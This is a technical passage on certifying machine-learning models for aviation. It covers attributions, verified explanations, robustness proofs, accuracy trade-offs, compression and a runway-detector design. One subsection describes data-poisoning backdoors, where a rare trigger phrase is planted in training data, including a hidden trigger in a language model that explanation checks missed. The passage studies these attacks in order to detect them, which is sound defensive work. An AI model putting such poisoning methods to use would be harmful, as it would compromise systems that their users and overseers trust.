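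When two sensors measure nearly the same thing, training may produce a model that relies mostly on sensor A or an equally accurate one that relies mostly on sensor B. A faithful ranking of the sensors by importance has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to give both models the same order. A ranking can't meet both requirements unless it may leave the sensors tied.

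*RoSHAP* deals with the instability by refitting the model many times on resampled data and reporting how much each score varies. This helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter in general. But an assessor has to judge one frozen model, and an average over the refitted models may misrepresent it.

### Reading the network's internals

Attributions link a model's inputs to its outputs without showing what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do. Older methods display the network's filters as pictures, or generate an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Cima and colleagues found both hard to use beyond the first layers. One well-known image network has 384 filters in a single layer, each 256 channels deep, and looking at them all would not show how they work together.

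Newer methods break the activity inside a network into a small number of recurring patterns, which researchers then try to name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes the result as a set of patterns that rebuilds the activity with little error. Rebuilding the activity accurately does not show that the network uses those patterns to reach its output.

Activation patching addresses that question by experiment. The small network from the section on proofs has the output h₁ − 0.5h₂. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 1.5 and the output is −0.25. For (1, 0), both units are 1 and the output is 0.5. If we run the first input again but overwrite h₁ with its value from the second run, the output rises to 0.25 and changes sign. Overwriting h₂ instead raises it only to 0, so h₁ accounts for two thirds of the difference between the two outputs. Unlike a heatmap,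 patching intervenes on the mechanism itself, but the result holds only for the inputs and replacement values tested.

By 2026, researchers could find internal parts of a network that influence a given output and test that influence directly. They had no method that accounts for everything a large network does, which they would need to supply the missing trace from requirements to code. This type of analysis is not sufficient evidence under any of the regulations and standards compared earlier. The closest thing to a regulator's opinion is a report by EASA and Daedalean, in which Cima and colleagues accept pictures of filters and units as sanity checks. Noisy filters may be a sign that a network needs more training, but a lack of noise does not show that the training was sufficient.

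### What an applicant can claim

Post-hoc explanations have revealed faults in models. In the best-known case, LIME showed on a new picture that a small classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background. Daedalean found a similar fault in a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mount, which suggested a cause and a remedy.

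In such cases it hardly matters whether the explanation was faithful, because engineers can test the suspicion. They can photograph huskies in snow and helicopters beside traffic cones, and see what the network does. If the explanation was wrong, they have lost little time. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want explanations to play a larger part in certification, and they report a comparable use in engineering. Researchers used SHAP to find the important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to act on them, and the controller worked well. Even so, *Explainable AI*, their paper, warns that explanations can be illusory and need to be validated too.

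Showing that a model has no fault is much harder than finding one. Cima and colleagues suggest using explanations to test the hypothesis that a model uses its data in the wrong way, and collecting enough evidence to reject it. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how often the method catches the fault and how often it flags sound models. Suppose one model in ten relies on some forbidden shortcut, and heatmaps reveal 60% of these without false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a shortcut falls from 10% to about 4%. If the heatmaps also flag 60% of sound models, the chance stays at 10%.

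For most networks, nobody knows these rates. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field still lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct, and later results on SHAP and integrated gradients give little reason to assume a high detection rate. If a heatmap reveals a fault, the applicant can include it in the certification file, along with the experiment that confirmed the fault and the test that showed it was gone. To use heatmaps that reveal no faults as evidence of safety, the applicant would first have to plant known faults in comparable models and report how many the method found.

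## Explanations backed by robustness proofs, and why neither property replaces the other

Heatmaps are not guaranteed to be faithful, but another kind of post-hoc explanation identifies a set of inputs and comes with a proof that they guarantee the output, however the remaining inputs vary within stated limits. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call these abductive explanations in *When to Trust AI*.

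### Inputs that settle the output

The cockpit warning from the previous section sounds if the aircraft is low (x₁) and either its wheels are up (x₂) or it is sinking fast (x₃). Suppose all three conditions hold. We can keep some inputs as they are and let the others take either value:

| Inputs kept | Worst case for the others | Does the warning always sound? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Wheels down, not sinking fast | No |
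| x₂ and x₃ | Aircraft high | No |
| x₁ and x₂ | Not sinking fast | Yes |
| x₁ and x₃ | Wheels down | Yes |

Both {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are sufficient for the warning, and removing any member from either set makes it insufficient. Low altitude (x₁) belongs to both sets, and only one of the other two conditions is needed with it. The Shapley scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 do not show which combinations guarantee the warning.

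For inputs that vary continuously, researchers limit the variation. A set S is sufficient for an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all other j

This is the definition of local robustness with some inputs held fixed. If S is empty, the two definitions are the same, so a program that proves local robustness can also check an explanation.

The explanation therefore depends on ε. The linear classifier 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, used earlier to illustrate distances, has a score of 0.5 at (1, 1). Changing x₁ by ε lowers the score by up to 2ε, and changing x₂ lowers it by up to ε:

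| ε | Largest drop from x₁ | Largest drop from x₂ | Inputs that must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Either one |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | x₁ |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Both |

At ε = 0.1 the explanation is empty, although the classifier uses both inputs. A model can therefore use an input even if varying it within the allowed range does not change the prediction. If every pixel of a lorry changes by 16 brightness levels, the lorry is still plainly visible, so a proof that such changes do not affect the prediction does not show that the network would recognise the scene without the lorry.

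### Dropping inputs one at a time

A sufficient set is minimal, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it, if dropping any one member makes it insufficient. The simplest way to find one uses a verifier repeatedly:

1. Start with every input fixed.
2. Pick an input and let it vary, together with all the inputs already released.
3. If the verifier proves that the output cannot change, release this input for good. If it finds a counterexample, keep the input fixed.
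4. Go on to the next input until none is left.

For the cockpit warning, the procedure tries to release each input in order. Releasing x₁ fails because the warning stops when the aircraft is high. Releasing x₂ succeeds because x₁ and x₃ are still on. Releasing x₃ as well fails because x₂ and x₃ could then both be off. The result is {x₁, x₃}, or {x₁, x₂} if x₃ comes before x₂. One pass is enough because an input that can change the output when few others vary can still do so when more vary.

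The example also shows why step 2 includes the inputs already released. x₂ and x₃ are each harmless when tested separately, but together they can stop the warning. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that separate tests do not justify releasing several inputs at once.

A minimal set need not be the smallest one. If the rule were "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} would be minimal. The order in which the program tests the inputs can greatly change the size of the set it finds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compares several orders on a small traffic-sign network. For the same network, images and ε, the explanations averaged 287 pixels with one order and 852 with an older one. An assessor who sees a large explanation therefore cannot tell whether the network needs that many pixels or the program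 tested them in a poor order.

### From seconds to hours

An image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so the simple procedure can require 784 proofs. De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, saves time in three ways. It tests pixels in large groups, halves any group that fails, and switches to testing pixels one at a time once a single pixel fails on its own. It starts each proof from the cases into which the previous proof split the problem. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the most damaging image found so far and changes only the new pixels.

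On the traffic-sign network, which has 100 hidden units, testing one pixel at a time took 688 seconds per image. Halving groups throughout took 477 seconds and FaVeX took 30. Larger networks are much slower, as the results for MNIST show. (The unit counts of the two largest networks are for slightly bigger images.)

| Hidden units | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image | Images tested |
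|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

The last two rows use a relaxed definition, which De Palma and colleagues introduced because proofs about large networks often time out. Under the usual definition, a pixel whose proof times out stays fixed. For the largest network, this took four hours per image and gave explanations of 452 pixels. All of them were included because their proofs timed out, so it was not known whether any of them could change the label.

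In the relaxed version, undecided pixels continue to vary along with the released ones, so the program searches a larger region and finds counterexamples more easily. Of the 457 pixels, it found counterexamples for 207 and left 250 undecided. In one example, the pixels with counterexamples showed a change that would turn the digit into another. That is useful to a reader, but an explanation that covers 58% of the picture is long, and the result for this network is based on three images.

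Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, release many pixels with a single calculation. They use linear bounds on the network to calculate an upper limit on each pixel's contribution to a change of label, like the drops of 2ε and ε in the linear example. Their program releases the pixels with the smallest limits, as long as the sum of those limits stays below the margin, then calculates tighter bounds and repeats. On one traffic-sign network, it took 7.4 seconds to find an explanation of 322 features, while an earlier program took 185 seconds to find one of 338. On another network it was also faster, but its explanations were larger (333 features against 313) because loose bounds can make an unnecessary pixel look necessary.

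Additive models are far easier to verify because each input has its own small network, so the verifier never has to analyse the whole model at once. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the number of proofs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The paper also states that verified explanations do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

*VeriX* (2022) applied the method to a small network that estimates an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway from grey images of 27 by 54 pixels. As expected, the explanations included the white lines, but they also included an area at the bottom middle of the image. The proof establishes that the pixels in an explanation are enough to hold the estimate steady, but engineers still have to find out why that area matters and whether it will look the same at another airport.

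### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Training a network to be robust can also improve its explanations, even without a robustness proof. The gradient heatmap of an ordinary image network often looks like noise, but in networks trained to be robust, the bright pixels tend to lie on the object and form recognisable shapes.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a reason. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If a model reacts less to changes that lead out of this part than to changes within it, its gradient must point roughly from one realistic image towards another. They found this pattern after adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a penalty on large gradients. They also found that models can be too robust, so more robustness does not always mean better gradients.

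Two classifiers from the section on robustness illustrate the idea. Suppose the only realistic inputs lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with one class at each end. The fragile classifier, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, has the gradient (2, −1), which points away from the line. The safer one, x₁ + x₂ − 1, has the gradient (1, 1), which points along it.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build this behaviour into training. Their networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the training loss comes from optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups to minimise the total distance between partners. They prove that for an ideally trained network, the gradient at an image points towards both the nearest adversarial example and the image's partner in the other class.

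The safer classifier behaves this way once we divide it by √2 to give it a constant of 1. Its score at (1, 1) is then 0.707. Moving that distance against the gradient leads to (0.5, 0.5), on the boundary, and moving twice as far leads to (0, 0), the example of the other class. An attack on such a network is therefore also a counterfactual that a person can understand. On real images, following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5. The results were less clear for ImageNet, possibly because it has 1,000 classes to pair.

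Serrurier and colleagues also compared heatmaps with records of which image parts people consider important. The heatmaps from their networks matched these records more closely than those from any of over 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match them.

However, how well an explanation agrees with people's expectations does not measure how faithful it is to the classifier. The gradients (2, −1) and (1, 1) both describe their own classifiers exactly, and the first looks odd because the first classifier is odd. If training made the heatmap tidy without changing how the network classifies inputs, an assessor would lose a warning sign.

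Serrurier and colleagues tested faithfulness by measuring the correlation between the heatmap scores of groups of pixels and the drop in the network's output when noise replaces those pixels. A perfect score would be 1. On ImageNet, gradient heatmaps scored 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for an ordinary one. On a task of distinguishing cats from dogs, they scored 0.091 and 0.080. The constrained networks did better on all four datasets, but even their heatmaps predicted the drop poorly.

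Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) also found, in *How Good is your Explanation?*, that explanations of Lipschitz networks generalise better and are more consistent. Thomas Fel worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. However, a Lipschitz bound does not guarantee stable gradients. The earlier model that returns the higher of two altimeter readings has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient jumps where the two readings are equal.

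### Two models that agree on every test

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that an applicant cannot rely on evidence of only one property, even if robustness and explanations support each other. Their separation theorem concerns two models, one sound and one compromised.

Suppose an aircraft has an icing sensor, but all the test flights took place in dry air, so the sensor's reading v was always zero. The sound model ignores v and computes a score s(x). The compromised model computes

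s′(x) = s(x) + W × v

where W is a large weight. On every test flight W × v is zero, so the two models give identical outputs. Their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage (how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one) are also identical, as is any other statistic of the sampled predictions. A test based only on these samples raises an alarm equally often for both models. In icy air v becomes 1, the compromised model's score jumps by W, and its answers may be wrong. Its sensitivity to v, however, was W all along.

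Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on artificial data with W = 8. Both models had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage. Once v became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%, while the sound one's stayed the same. The similarity between the models' sensitivity profiles was 0.19, where 1 means identical. If v varies slightly in testing instead of staying at exactly zero, the statistics still differ only slightly.

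The mathematics is simple and correct. Software engineers have the same problem with code that their tests never run, but they can find that code by measuring structural coverage.

### The attack that stayed below the limit

In a more realistic experiment, an attacker tampered with the training data of a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward most. The attacker added a rare phrase to some of the heavily forwarded training messages. The model learned the phrase as a shortcut, so adding it to any other message usually made the model predict heavy forwarding. Shakhovska and colleagues measured how far the model's profile of feature weights had moved from that of a clean model, with 0 meaning no change:

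| Heavily forwarded training messages with the phrase | Successful attacks | Accuracy in validation | Coverage | Change in profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 73% | 90% | 0.098 |
| 15% | 66% | 75% | 89% | 0.105 |
| 35% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 0.120 |
| 60% | 84% | 82% | 89% | 0.150 |
| 80% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 0.177 |

Accuracy rose because the validation messages also contained the phrase, which made them easier to classify. Only the profile changed in a way that could have served as a warning. But Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for an acceptable change at 0.20, so the model would have passed their check at every strength of attack. An untampered model trained on 1,200 messages had a change of 0.238 and would have failed. A person reading the weights would have done better, since half of the 20 features whose weights grew most came from the planted phrase.

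The check missed a hidden trigger in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. When the trigger phrase appeared in 20% of one class of training messages, 99% of attacks succeeded, while coverage on clean messages barely changed. Integrated gradients calculated on clean messages did not reveal the trigger because those messages did not contain it. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limitation of their method.

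### What separates the two kinds of evidence

The language-model result suggests that the important distinction is whether a check examines points outside the test data, not whether it examines predictions or explanations. Suppose the compromised model contained 8 × max(0, v − 0.5) instead of 8 × v. Its sensitivity to v would be zero at v = 0, so a sensitivity map calculated on the test flights would look sound. The theorem's proof avoids this by measuring sensitivity on reference inputs in which every input varies, which include points that the test data do not contain.

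A robustness proof also covers such points. But Shakhovska and colleagues place certified robustness on the "prediction side", with accuracy and coverage. This contradicts their own definition, which limits prediction-side evidence to what depends only on sampled inputs, labels and outputs. In their artificial example, the weights that generated the data have a combined length of 3.05, and adding the planted weight of 8 raises it to 8.56. Dividing a score of 1 by these lengths gives certified radii of 0.33 and 0.12. A certificate that lets v vary would therefore differ between the two models, although their test results are identical.

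Access to the weights is not essential either, because anyone who can run the compromised model with v set to 1 will see its output jump. Randomised smoothing, which also works without the weights, varies v along with every other input. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that buyers of closed models need audits with access to the internals, but their theorem supports this only for buyers who cannot choose the test inputs.

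Robustness proofs can also miss a hidden trigger. A verifier that keeps v fixed at zero will not detect W. If the trigger is a sticker that completely changes 100 pixels, a proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not cover it. Somebody has to choose a region that includes the trigger, just as they have to choose the right reference inputs for a sensitivity map.

The word "explanation" also suggests more than the theorem proves. A sensitivity map may consist of thousands of numbers, and the proof does not require that a person can understand them. An assessor who has only the submitted model cannot compute the fidelity score, because it measures the distance from a trusted reference model. The theorem is a good argument for looking beyond test results, but it does not show that heatmaps for pilots or doctors are necessary.

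### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues use the theorem to propose a practical "competence envelope", the range of operating conditions in which both the predictions and the explanations meet set limits. For the Telegram model, coverage had to be at least 88% and the change in profile at most 0.20. They tested five training-set sizes in each of five months. Only four of the 25 combinations met both limits, all in January or February with at least 2,400 training messages.

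The two checks failed under different conditions. With 300 training messages, January coverage was satisfactory at 91%, but the change in profile was too large at 0.33. With 4,000 messages, the change was only 0.13, but coverage had fallen to 81% by May because the news had changed. Shakhovska and colleagues take this as evidence that neither check can replace the other.

Some of this independence comes from the choice of measures. A linear model's profile depends only on its weights, which were fixed after training in January, so later news could not have changed it. Coverage is also unusually easy to achieve, since a weak model can reach it with larger sets. January accuracy was 72% with 300 messages and 87% with 4,000, so an ordinary accuracy requirement could have caught the shortage of data without using explanations.

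### Guarantees that are hard to read

A formal guarantee can be as hard to understand as the network it protects. In reinforcement learning, a shield is a runtime monitor that blocks actions too likely to break a safety rule. Engineers calculate it from a model of the environment, typically as a table of permitted actions for thousands of situations. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a table does not show people why an action is forbidden.

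The solution is a set of small decision trees. In one example, an operator asks why a vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed when an object is 4 metres ahead. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. A third diagram shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 2 metres, and even braking then ends in a collision within two steps.

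The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they explained. An assessor can compare the trees with the safety requirements, but the guarantee depends on how well the model of the environment matches reality. The trees explain only which actions the shield permits, and when it permits several, an opaque network still chooses among them.

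## What robustness costs in accuracy, and where the requirements conflict

Training that makes a network harder to fool usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs comes from a normal distribution with mean η × y and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is a small number.

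With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak input matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. To achieve high accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak inputs and largely ignore x₁.

Now suppose an attacker may change each input by 0.06, which is 2η. The attacker leaves x₁ alone and moves the mean of every weak input from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, so the weak inputs look as if they came from the other class. This limits any classifier that has an ordinary accuracy of 99%:

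1. In 5% of ordinary examples, x₁ is wrong and only the weak inputs point to the right label. The classifier can afford errors in 1% of all examples, so it has to follow the weak inputs in at least four fifths of these cases.
2. After the attack, x₁ is right and the weak inputs point to the wrong label in 95% of examples. The classifier cannot tell these from the cases in step 1, so it again follows the weak inputs at least four fifths of the time.
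3. It is therefore right in at most one fifth of the 95%, or 19%.

In the remaining 5% of attacked examples, every input points to the wrong label. A classifier that went against all its inputs would lose far more ordinary accuracy than it gained here. The general bound is

accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is the probability that x₁ is right and δ is the ordinary error rate. It holds if p is at least 0.5 and less than 1, and if the attacker can change each input by at least 2η. With p = 0.95, an ordinary accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% under attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% on both. More training data cannot help, because the bound also applies to a classifier that knows the distributions exactly.

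### Why real images may be different

The attack in this task is large enough to move the weak inputs from one class to the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the usual attacks were too small to do this in the four image collections they checked. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one value, while the usual attack changes each value by at most eight. Classes in the other three collections were also far enough apart, once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

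If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is both robust and perfectly accurate. A cat picture altered by ε is within ε of the cat class and at least 2r − ε from every other class, so its label stays correct as long as ε is less than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 levels.

But constructing this classifier would require every possible picture of a cat, and Yang and colleagues measured only a finite sample. They accept that the true classes may be closer together than the classes in their sample. The small study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that they are, since about 10% of images attacked within eight levels no longer matched their label to a human viewer. A proof that a good classifier exists also does not provide a method for training it.

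The stronger evidence that the loss of accuracy may be avoidable comes from training. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images, so much of its resistance was limited to the images it had trained on. They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training to reduce such memorising. On photographs of house numbers, one robust network's accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on ordinary images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. Since both figures rose, at least part of the loss had come from the training method.

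Real images seem to contain something like the weak inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats a well-known experiment in which researchers slightly alter training images so that a network gives them different labels, then train a new network on the altered images with those labels. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classifies ordinary test images better than chance. Fragile patterns therefore carry information about the class, and a network that stops using them may lose accuracy, although the experiment does not show that an accurate classifier needs them.

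### The size of the loss

Papers on robust networks rarely state how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel collected these figures for the 186 models on the robustness leaderboards:

| Benchmark and attack size | Average loss against an ordinary network of the same design (percentage points) | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 99.5% |
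| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 14.0 | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The first column of figures is the fairest measure of how much robust training reduces accuracy, but it covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an exact match. The last two columns also reflect differences in design and training data.

The loss of accuracy looks worse when counted in errors, as safety analysis does. The most robust ImageNet model makes 2.4 times as many errors on unmodified images as the best standard model. On CIFAR-10, where robustness is measured against changes of up to 8/255, the most robust model makes 13 times as many.

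Whether robustness is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The robust ImageNet model is right on 62.1% of attacked images. If the ordinary model fails on all of them, the robust model gives more right answers overall only when more than 16% of images are attacked. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars: they will mostly meet ordinary road signs, so a designer may prefer a more accurate network to a robust one. However, average accuracy is a poor guide where an attacker can choose the worst moment.

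### What more data and larger models have done

Making a model robust now lowers its accuracy on ordinary images less than it did in 2018. That year, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training at 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 79.6%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under attack and 95.76% on ordinary images, the latter 3.7 points below the best ordinary model.

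Most of their gain came from the training data. Trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images, their smaller network scored 77.2% on ordinary images and 56.9% under a simple attack. When nine out of ten training images came from an image generator, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. A larger network and five times as many passes through the data added one to four points to each score, with robustness measured under the stronger standard attack. Accuracy and robustness rose together, which fits Yang and colleagues' account better than a fixed trade-off does.

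This approach takes a lot of computation and may not improve robustness much further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images and still predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of robust models in Bunzel's list rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, still almost 14 points below the best ordinary model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

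### Guarding against one disturbance and weakening another

A certification team also has to decide which disturbances matter most, because protection against one can reduce protection against another. Suppose two sensors read (3, 1) for one class and (−3, −1) for the other. One classifier uses only the sign of x₁, and another uses the sign of x₁ + x₂:

| Disturbance | Largest change that x₁ alone withstands | Largest change that x₁ + x₂ withstands |
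|---|---|---|
| One sensor is wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Both sensors are wrong, each by up to the amount shown | 3 | 2 |

No classifier can combine the better figure from each row, because it would have to give the reading (0.5, −1) both labels. That reading could come from (3, 1), with errors of 2.5 and 2, or from (−3, −1), with an error of 3.5 in the first sensor alone. This proves the conflict for this example, but its severity in a real system depends on the data and the size of the disturbances.

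*Generalist++* (2025) describes a method of training image models that addresses two separate problems: the loss of accuracy and the conflict between robustness to different types of attack. On ImageNet, the method raised one network's ordinary accuracy from 68.46% to 68.70% and the share of images that withstood every type of attack by 0.95 percentage points. Better training can therefore ease both problems at once, though only slightly so far.

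### What a guarantee adds to the cost

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that how robust a model is and whether its robustness can be proved are independent. A network may resist every known attack without there being any way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier has an exact guarantee, but that guarantee may cover only tiny changes to the input. A team that wants both robustness and proof usually has to train the model so that its robustness can be proved.

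The small network from the section on proofs shows why this reduces accuracy. Its output was negative throughout the region, but interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 0.05. Certified training minimises the worst loss that such bounds allow, so it would penalise the network for that 0.05 and change its weights, even though its outputs were already correct. Restricting the network to weights that interval arithmetic can verify leaves less freedom to fit the data.

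The loss of accuracy is large in practice. As reported earlier, a CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness at 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of about 57%, compared with 93.6% for the leader in tested robustness. The loss is smaller with randomised smoothing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% ordinary accuracy, with 44.3% of images certified at a Euclidean radius of 0.75. Doubling the noise left the share certified at 0.75 unchanged and raised the share certified at a radius of 2 from 8.5% to 12.5%.

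Nobody has shown that the extra loss of accuracy is necessary, and recent methods reduce it by mixing the two kinds of training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while keeping its interval bounds tight. This raised the share of images certified by up to 5.4 percentage points over a rival imitation method. Larger models do not always help. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that making its Lipschitz networks still larger improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and attributes this to the small dataset.

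### Fitting the model onto the aircraft

Onboard computers have limited memory, so engineers often compress a trained network by storing its weights with fewer digits or by deleting the less important ones, which is called pruning. Suppose a linear image classifier has 3,072 weights between −1 and 1, and each is rounded to one of 256 levels. For an image at half brightness, the rounding typically shifts the score by about 0.06. A shift of that size can change the label of an image that scores 0.05, but not of one that scores 0.5.

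Compression can also change an explanation while the outputs stay the same. Suppose a model estimates altitude as 0.6a + 0.4b, where a and b are the readings from two altimeters, and pruning reduces the formula to a. Both versions give the same answer when the altimeters agree, so test flights with working instruments would reveal no difference. But the first altimeter now accounts for 100% of the estimate instead of 60%. If only that altimeter reads 10 metres too high, the error grows from 6 metres to 10.

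The arithmetic proves that this can happen, and Shakhovska and colleagues report that in their experiments, their check on explanations failed when the model was compressed. An applicant who explained the trained model therefore has to repeat that work on the compressed version installed in the aircraft.

### More parts to follow and more to read

Combining several models can make a system more reliable. If three networks each err on 5% of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 0.7%. Combining models can also reduce the accuracy lost in making a system robust. In Bunzel's list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier comes closest to the best ordinary model, with accuracy 4.3 points lower.

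Adding redundancy to make a system more robust can make it harder to follow. An assessor can read the 64 endpoints of a six-level decision tree one by one, but a vote among three such trees has up to 262,144 combinations. That count is exact, but whether people will understand the whole system less well still has to be tested. A monitor may even make the system easier to understand, because a check against satellite navigation is simpler than the network it monitors.

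Monitors that reject low-confidence answers can conflict with robust training. Salvatore and colleagues put the confidence of robust CIFAR-10 networks in their correct answers at 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks. A monitor that rejects every answer below 80% confidence would work well with an ordinary network but would reject many correct answers from a robust one. Engineers who know about this problem can correct it by rescaling the confidence scores.

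An explanation short enough to read in time can point to the wrong answer. Suppose two inputs add 0.5 and 0.4 to a score and twenty others subtract 0.05 each. The total is −0.1, so the answer is "no", although the two most important inputs both count towards "yes". A list that starts with the largest contributions has to include 21 of the 22 before its sum turns negative. A pilot reading one entry per second would need 21 seconds, during which an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second would travel about 1.5 kilometres.

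An explanation of a model like this one cannot be both complete and short, because the model's output does not depend mainly on a few inputs. Models with a few dominant inputs can have explanations that are both short and nearly complete. EASA sets separate objectives for engineers and pilots, which allows an applicant to write a full version and a short one, but the applicant then has to show that the short version does not mislead.

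### Three designs for a runway detector

A team has to settle these conflicts together when it chooses a design. For example, a camera system might show the pilot where the runway is. The hazard assessment classes an undetected wrong position as a major failure, so the system needs assurance level C and may have this failure at most once in 100,000 flight hours. This example assumes one approach per flight hour. A monitor compares each position with satellite navigation and withdraws it if the two disagree, but misses one wrong position in 1,000.

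The team considers an ordinary network, the same network with adversarial training, and a readable design in which conventional software finds straight edges and a short list of rules decides whether they form a runway. Figures with an asterisk are illustrative:

| Demand | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Edges and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position on ordinary approaches | 0.3%* | 0.7%* | 3%* |
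| Undetected wrong positions per 100,000 approaches (limit: 1) | 0.3* | 0.7* | 3* |
| Wrong position under a small deliberate change | 100%* | 38%* | Unknown until tested |
| Proof of local robustness | Very difficult | Difficult, and only for small regions | Exact for the rules; the edge finder needs its own analysis |
| Trace to requirements | Through the data only | Through the data only | Every rule and line of code |
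| Explanation for engineers | Heatmaps | Heatmaps, usually clearer | The rules themselves |
| Explanation for the pilot | Outline of the runway | Outline of the runway | Outline, and the rule that failed if there is none |

The 0.7% and 38% are based on the ratio of errors and the failure rate under attack for the ImageNet models above, and the figures for a real runway detector could be very different. All three designs would also need separate tests in fog, rain and low sun.

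On these figures, the ordinary network is furthest below the limit but has the weakest explanations. Its heatmaps would count as evidence of safety only after a test with planted faults. Adversarial training more than doubles the errors on ordinary approaches, and it reduces total errors only if someone attacks more than about one approach in 156. But an attacker who can alter the camera image might also jam satellite navigation, which would disable the monitor. If security analysts consider that realistic, the robust network is the better of the two, though a failure rate of 38% would still be far too high without another safeguard.

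The readable design exceeds the limit by a factor of three, but it could meet the limit with a better monitor, one that misses no more than one wrong position in 3,000. To show this by the rule of three, the team would need to stage about 9,000 errors instead of 3,000, and the monitor would have to catch them all. For some teams, 6,000 extra tests may be cheaper than defending a network that nobody can read. The pilot would still lose the display on about 3% of approaches, ten times as often as with the ordinary network. If the airline needs the display on 99% of approaches, the readable design would fall short even with a better monitor.

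## Who needs an explanation, and whether it improves decisions

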